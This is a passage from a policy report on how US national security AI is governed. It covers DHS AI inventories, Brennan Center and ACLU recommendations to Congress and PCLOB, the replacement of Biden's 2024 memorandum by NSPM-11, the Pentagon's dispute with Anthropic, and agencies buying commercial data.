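The entry for Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that ICE has used since May 2025, shows how both could be right. Asked on the form whether the agency monitors the app for harm to privacy and civil rights, DHS answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gave no results or error rate. According to the entry, ICE also does not test or evaluate the app's matching models, which belong to another part of DHS. The entry is close to what Patel meant by a sanitized report, though it appeared under different rules.

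The public list has also been incomplete. Lawfare reported, based on records that advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit, that ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. According to EconoTimes, the DHS inspector general found in an audit that the department had left 66 uses off its public list without formally justifying the omissions. FedScoop reported that DHS's 2026 inventory update came months after OMB's deadline of 3 April.

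The inventory does let outsiders see how DHS classifies its tools. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counted 238 uses:

- 55 that DHS called high-impact
- 134 that it called not high-impact
- 49 that the rules presumed to be high-impact but that DHS decided were not.

DHS therefore removed the label from almost half the uses that had it. One of the 49 is ELITE, which extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help ICE officers find people. DHS says the tool's output is not a "principal basis" for any decision with significant effects, because officers check the leads before acting. Tech Policy Press answered that ELITE helps ICE decide which neighbourhoods to raid.

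People can have that argument only because DHS had to list ELITE and publish its classification. The framework's inventory covered only high-impact uses, so if an agency had decided that a similar national security tool fell below the threshold, the tool would not have appeared even on the secret list sent to the White House.

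## What did it recommend, and what has happened since?

The Brennan Center proposed rules for national security AI well before the White House released the memorandum. In December 2023 Patel gave a group of senators five recommendations, all addressed to Congress. On 1 July 2024 the ACLU and Brennan Center sent a different list to PCLOB, which can investigate and advise but not make law.

### Five requests to Congress

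Patel first asked Congress to state clearly that the general federal AI rules also applied to intelligence agencies and national security systems. Those rules had three overlapping exemptions, one for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, one for sensitive law enforcement and security information, and one for national security systems. Because of these exemptions, even the chief AI officers, whom OMB was about to put in charge of evaluating AI, would have no authority over national security systems.

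She also asked for a stronger PCLOB or a new oversight body, a proposal she and Toomey developed the following year. She called as well for a comprehensive privacy law that would restrict how the government acquires, uses and shares data from third parties. Intelligence, homeland security and law enforcement agencies would need to meet strict standards before using such data.

Patel's proposals on transparency went beyond AI inventories. Agencies such as DHS already publish privacy notices about many of their systems, but she told senators that these rarely show how different systems interact. Agencies also skip notices for new applications when they consider them covered by an earlier one. She suggested supplementing the notices with the reports that federal law requires on data mining, meaning programmes that search data for patterns in order to predict terrorism or crime.

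The last recommendation concerned people wrongly flagged by an AI system. Congress would require DHS, the FBI and similar agencies to review their complaint procedures and adapt them to AI, and the Attorney General would check whether the revised procedures satisfied the constitutional right to due process. This is somewhat at odds with Patel's distrust of internal review, because the Attorney General runs the department that includes the FBI.

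### What PCLOB was asked to do

The ACLU and the Brennan Center wanted PCLOB to examine five uses of AI in depth: collecting and analysing communications and social media, screening travellers and immigrants, facial recognition, choosing targets for lethal strikes, and protecting "soft targets" in the United States. They urged the board to define AI broadly, because even a simple rule can get a traveller detained at the border. DHS's Automated Targeting System, for example, applies secret rules to judge whether travellers pose a threat, and nobody outside the government knew whether it used AI.

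Their strictest proposal was a standard for when agencies must refrain from using an AI system or stop using it. Any one of three conditions would be enough:

- the agency has not tested the system sufficiently
- the system is unreliable or otherwise ineffective
- the agency cannot effectively mitigate the risks to privacy, civil liberties, civil rights or safety.

The 2024 framework came close to meeting the first two conditions, because it told agencies not to use a system that failed realistic testing. It departed from the third by letting an agency weigh the remaining risks against the benefits. For example, a watchlisting tool might find a few real suspects but also flag many innocent travellers, with no good way for the agency to correct the errors. Under the framework, officials could keep using the tool if they decided that finding the suspects justified those errors, whereas the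 submission's standard would require them to stop. But no security tool is free of risk, so someone applying that standard would still have to decide how much mitigation counts as effective.

The submission also recommended that PCLOB compile an inventory of counterterrorism AI to settle which systems fall under which rules. The inventory would record which systems agencies had labelled national security systems, why, and whether they also used those systems for policing or immigration. PCLOB would publish as much of it as it could. The board lost its quorum about six months after the submission.

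For classified systems, the ACLU and the Brennan Center asked PCLOB to press agencies to disclose at least that a system exists, what it is for, roughly how it works and what legal rules govern it. They cited estimates that the government could safely release 50 to 90 percent of classified documents. Those estimates cover classified documents in general, so they don't show how much of the material on AI is safe to publish.

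### How long the 2024 rules lasted

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Soon afterwards he ordered officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). He did not rescind the national security memorandum at the same time, although LawAI, a legal research group, noted that January that he could do so immediately. LawAI also thought some continuity plausible.

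The memorandum stayed in force for more than 16 months after the order that had called for it ended. Its minimum practices took effect in April 2025, and that month a speaker on Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* said the memorandum was "still in place". The safeguards therefore formally bound agencies for a little over 13 months, all under a different president from the one who issued them.

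On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which rescinded NSM-25. According to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*, the new memorandum said Biden's had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left the military dangerously dependent on single suppliers. The framework was also rescinded, Patel reported in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026).

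### What NSPM-11 put in their place

NSPM-11 is mainly meant to speed up the adoption of AI, and it directs agency heads to adapt their policies and contracts accordingly. But it also bars agencies from using AI to censor speech, build in ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, NTD reported. Agencies' use of AI must also "always be consistent with United States civil liberties" and with the Constitution and privacy law. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for ensuring this.

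The ban on unlawful surveillance has the same weakness as the 2024 bans on acting "unlawfully", because the law already forbids the conduct. The word "unauthorized" may add something, since an analyst could break an agency's rules without breaking the law, but the agency can usually change those rules. The commitment to civil liberties is broader, though Patel objected that it "provides no details" on how agencies should carry it out.

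She also reported that the administration planned to issue a policy framework on AI governance and safeguards in September 2026. It is unclear whether it met that date or whether the full text will be public. Until the framework is in place, agencies have only general principles under NSPM-11, where they previously had nine bans, a list of high-impact uses and a dozen minimum practices.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. EPIC had joined the Brennan Center's coalition letter in 2024. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, described the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI.

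Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, was much more positive. ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed "key actions" that would help the country adopt AI while keeping military use of AI in line with American values and the chain of command. But ARI asked Congress to strengthen the AI provisions in the defence bill for fiscal 2027, so it evidently did not think the memorandum was enough.

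Two experts assessed Trump's memorandum in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen read it favourably. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, thought it included some commonsense changes but that its central problem was credibility, according to CERL's *Trump admin AI memo has a ‘credibility problem’*. He wanted Congress to watch national security AI closely.

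Klare, writing in *Arms Control Today*, saw the memorandum, together with an executive order on AI security from the same week, as a sign of growing caution. He seems to contradict EPIC because he was comparing June 2026 with the relatively free hand that Trump had first given AI companies, while EPIC was comparing it with Biden's rules. NSPM-11 can be stricter than Trump's earlier policy and still much looser than the framework it replaced. EPIC's comparison is the relevant one for the Brennan Center's main concern, binding safeguards for people whom agencies watch or flag.

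### From rules of use to suppliers and data

The Brennan Center had widened its criticism by the time Trump signed NSPM-11. In March 2026, Toh and Ayoub wrote about the business side of military AI, which Patel's 2023 recommendations had barely covered. They warned that the Pentagon was spending tens of billions of dollars to adopt new technology "at breakneck speed", and that without oversight and safeguards this could endanger lives and civil liberties.

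An explainer the Brennan Center published the same month warned that if technology companies own the software behind the military's most sensitive systems, the Pentagon has less control over that software and less ability to see how it works. An agency can hardly do a serious risk assessment of a model it cannot inspect. Dependence on suppliers is also a concern in NSPM-11, but there the concern is that a single company could leave troops exposed.

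A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic made the question of suppliers more urgent. The military had put Anthropic's model Claude on its classified systems under a pilot contract that prohibited using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, the Pentagon wanted to replace those terms with permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to blacklist it from defence contracts, and the company sued. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

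The Pentagon's chief technology officer said no extra restriction was necessary, because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Patel replied in July that this depends on what counts as surveillance. The government counts neither the records it buys from data brokers nor foreign intelligence programmes, although these programmes sweep up Americans' communications without a warrant.

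Her argument about purchased data starts with two Supreme Court decisions. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended that reasoning to shorter periods, since even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Agencies say these limits apply only when they force a company to hand over records, so they buy similar data.

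The US military's purchases of commercial data appear to be large. *Motherboard* reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon acknowledges buying commercial data but has not disclosed how much.

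Patel thought large language models made these holdings more dangerous. Older tools generally linked records through a shared detail such as a name or phone number. A language model can also link them through the content and style of what someone wrote. In recent studies she cited, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a set of redacted interviews. An agency interested in the Portland organiser could buy her phone's location history and ask a model which anonymous accounts match her writing style. It could also start without a name and ask who in the data is likely to join an immigration protest.

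She also warned that models can give wrong answers that sound confident and that analysts may trust them too much. Part of her evidence is an OpenAI report on a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence of how often 2026 models make mistakes. Her privacy argument doesn't depend on those mistakes, because a more accurate model would wrongly flag fewer people but expose more about everyone in the data.

Patel argued that the law should depend on the result, a vast collection of Americans' information, however the government obtained it. Defenders of these purchases can point out that advertisers and foreign governments may buy much of the same information, so a ban would deny it only to American agencies. But those agencies can put people on watchlists, which advertisers cannot do.

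Separate 2024 rules cover commercial data that intelligence agencies buy, and Patel found the same fault in them as in the AI framework. They call for extra protection of "sensitive" data but do not name location tracking as an example. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, and which of the suggested controls to apply. A day later, in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), Patel extended the argument to foreign intelligence, where she thought language models were weakening the rules that protect Americans.

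### Which recommendations took effect

Congress came closest to acting on government data purchases. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The bill had support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026.

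The defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 did less for the Brennan Center's agenda. It required the Pentagon to set up a team to develop common standards for assessing its AI models. That could lead to better testing, but the team is internal to the Pentagon and has no authority over the CIA or DHS. In November 2026, the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* (Ruppert, 2026) described "growing momentum" for regulation.

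The table covers Patel's five recommendations to Congress and two from the PCLOB submission.

| Recommendation | Who would have to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the general AI rules to national security systems | Congress | Partly adopted, then withdrawn. The White House wrote similar but weaker rules in 2024, which Trump rescinded |
| Independent oversight of national security AI | Congress | Not adopted |
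| A privacy law covering data from third parties | Congress | Not adopted. One bill on purchased data passed the House only |
| Inventories and better public reporting | Congress | Partly adopted, then withdrawn. The 2024 inventories went to the White House, not the public |
| A way for people to challenge AI-informed decisions | Congress, DHS, the FBI and the Attorney General | Not adopted for the public. The 2024 rules gave some rights to federal employees |
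| Stop using AI that is untested, unreliable or too risky | PCLOB, then the agencies | Partly adopted, then withdrawn. Agencies could waive the 2024 version |
| More resources for internal overseers | PCLOB, then the agencies | Required on paper in 2024, but the Trump administration cut staff in 2025 |

The partial successes all came from the White House, although Patel had asked Congress to act. Biden could extend safeguards to national security agencies without a vote, and Trump could remove them in the same way. The September framework could bring some of them back, but a later president could revoke it just as easily.
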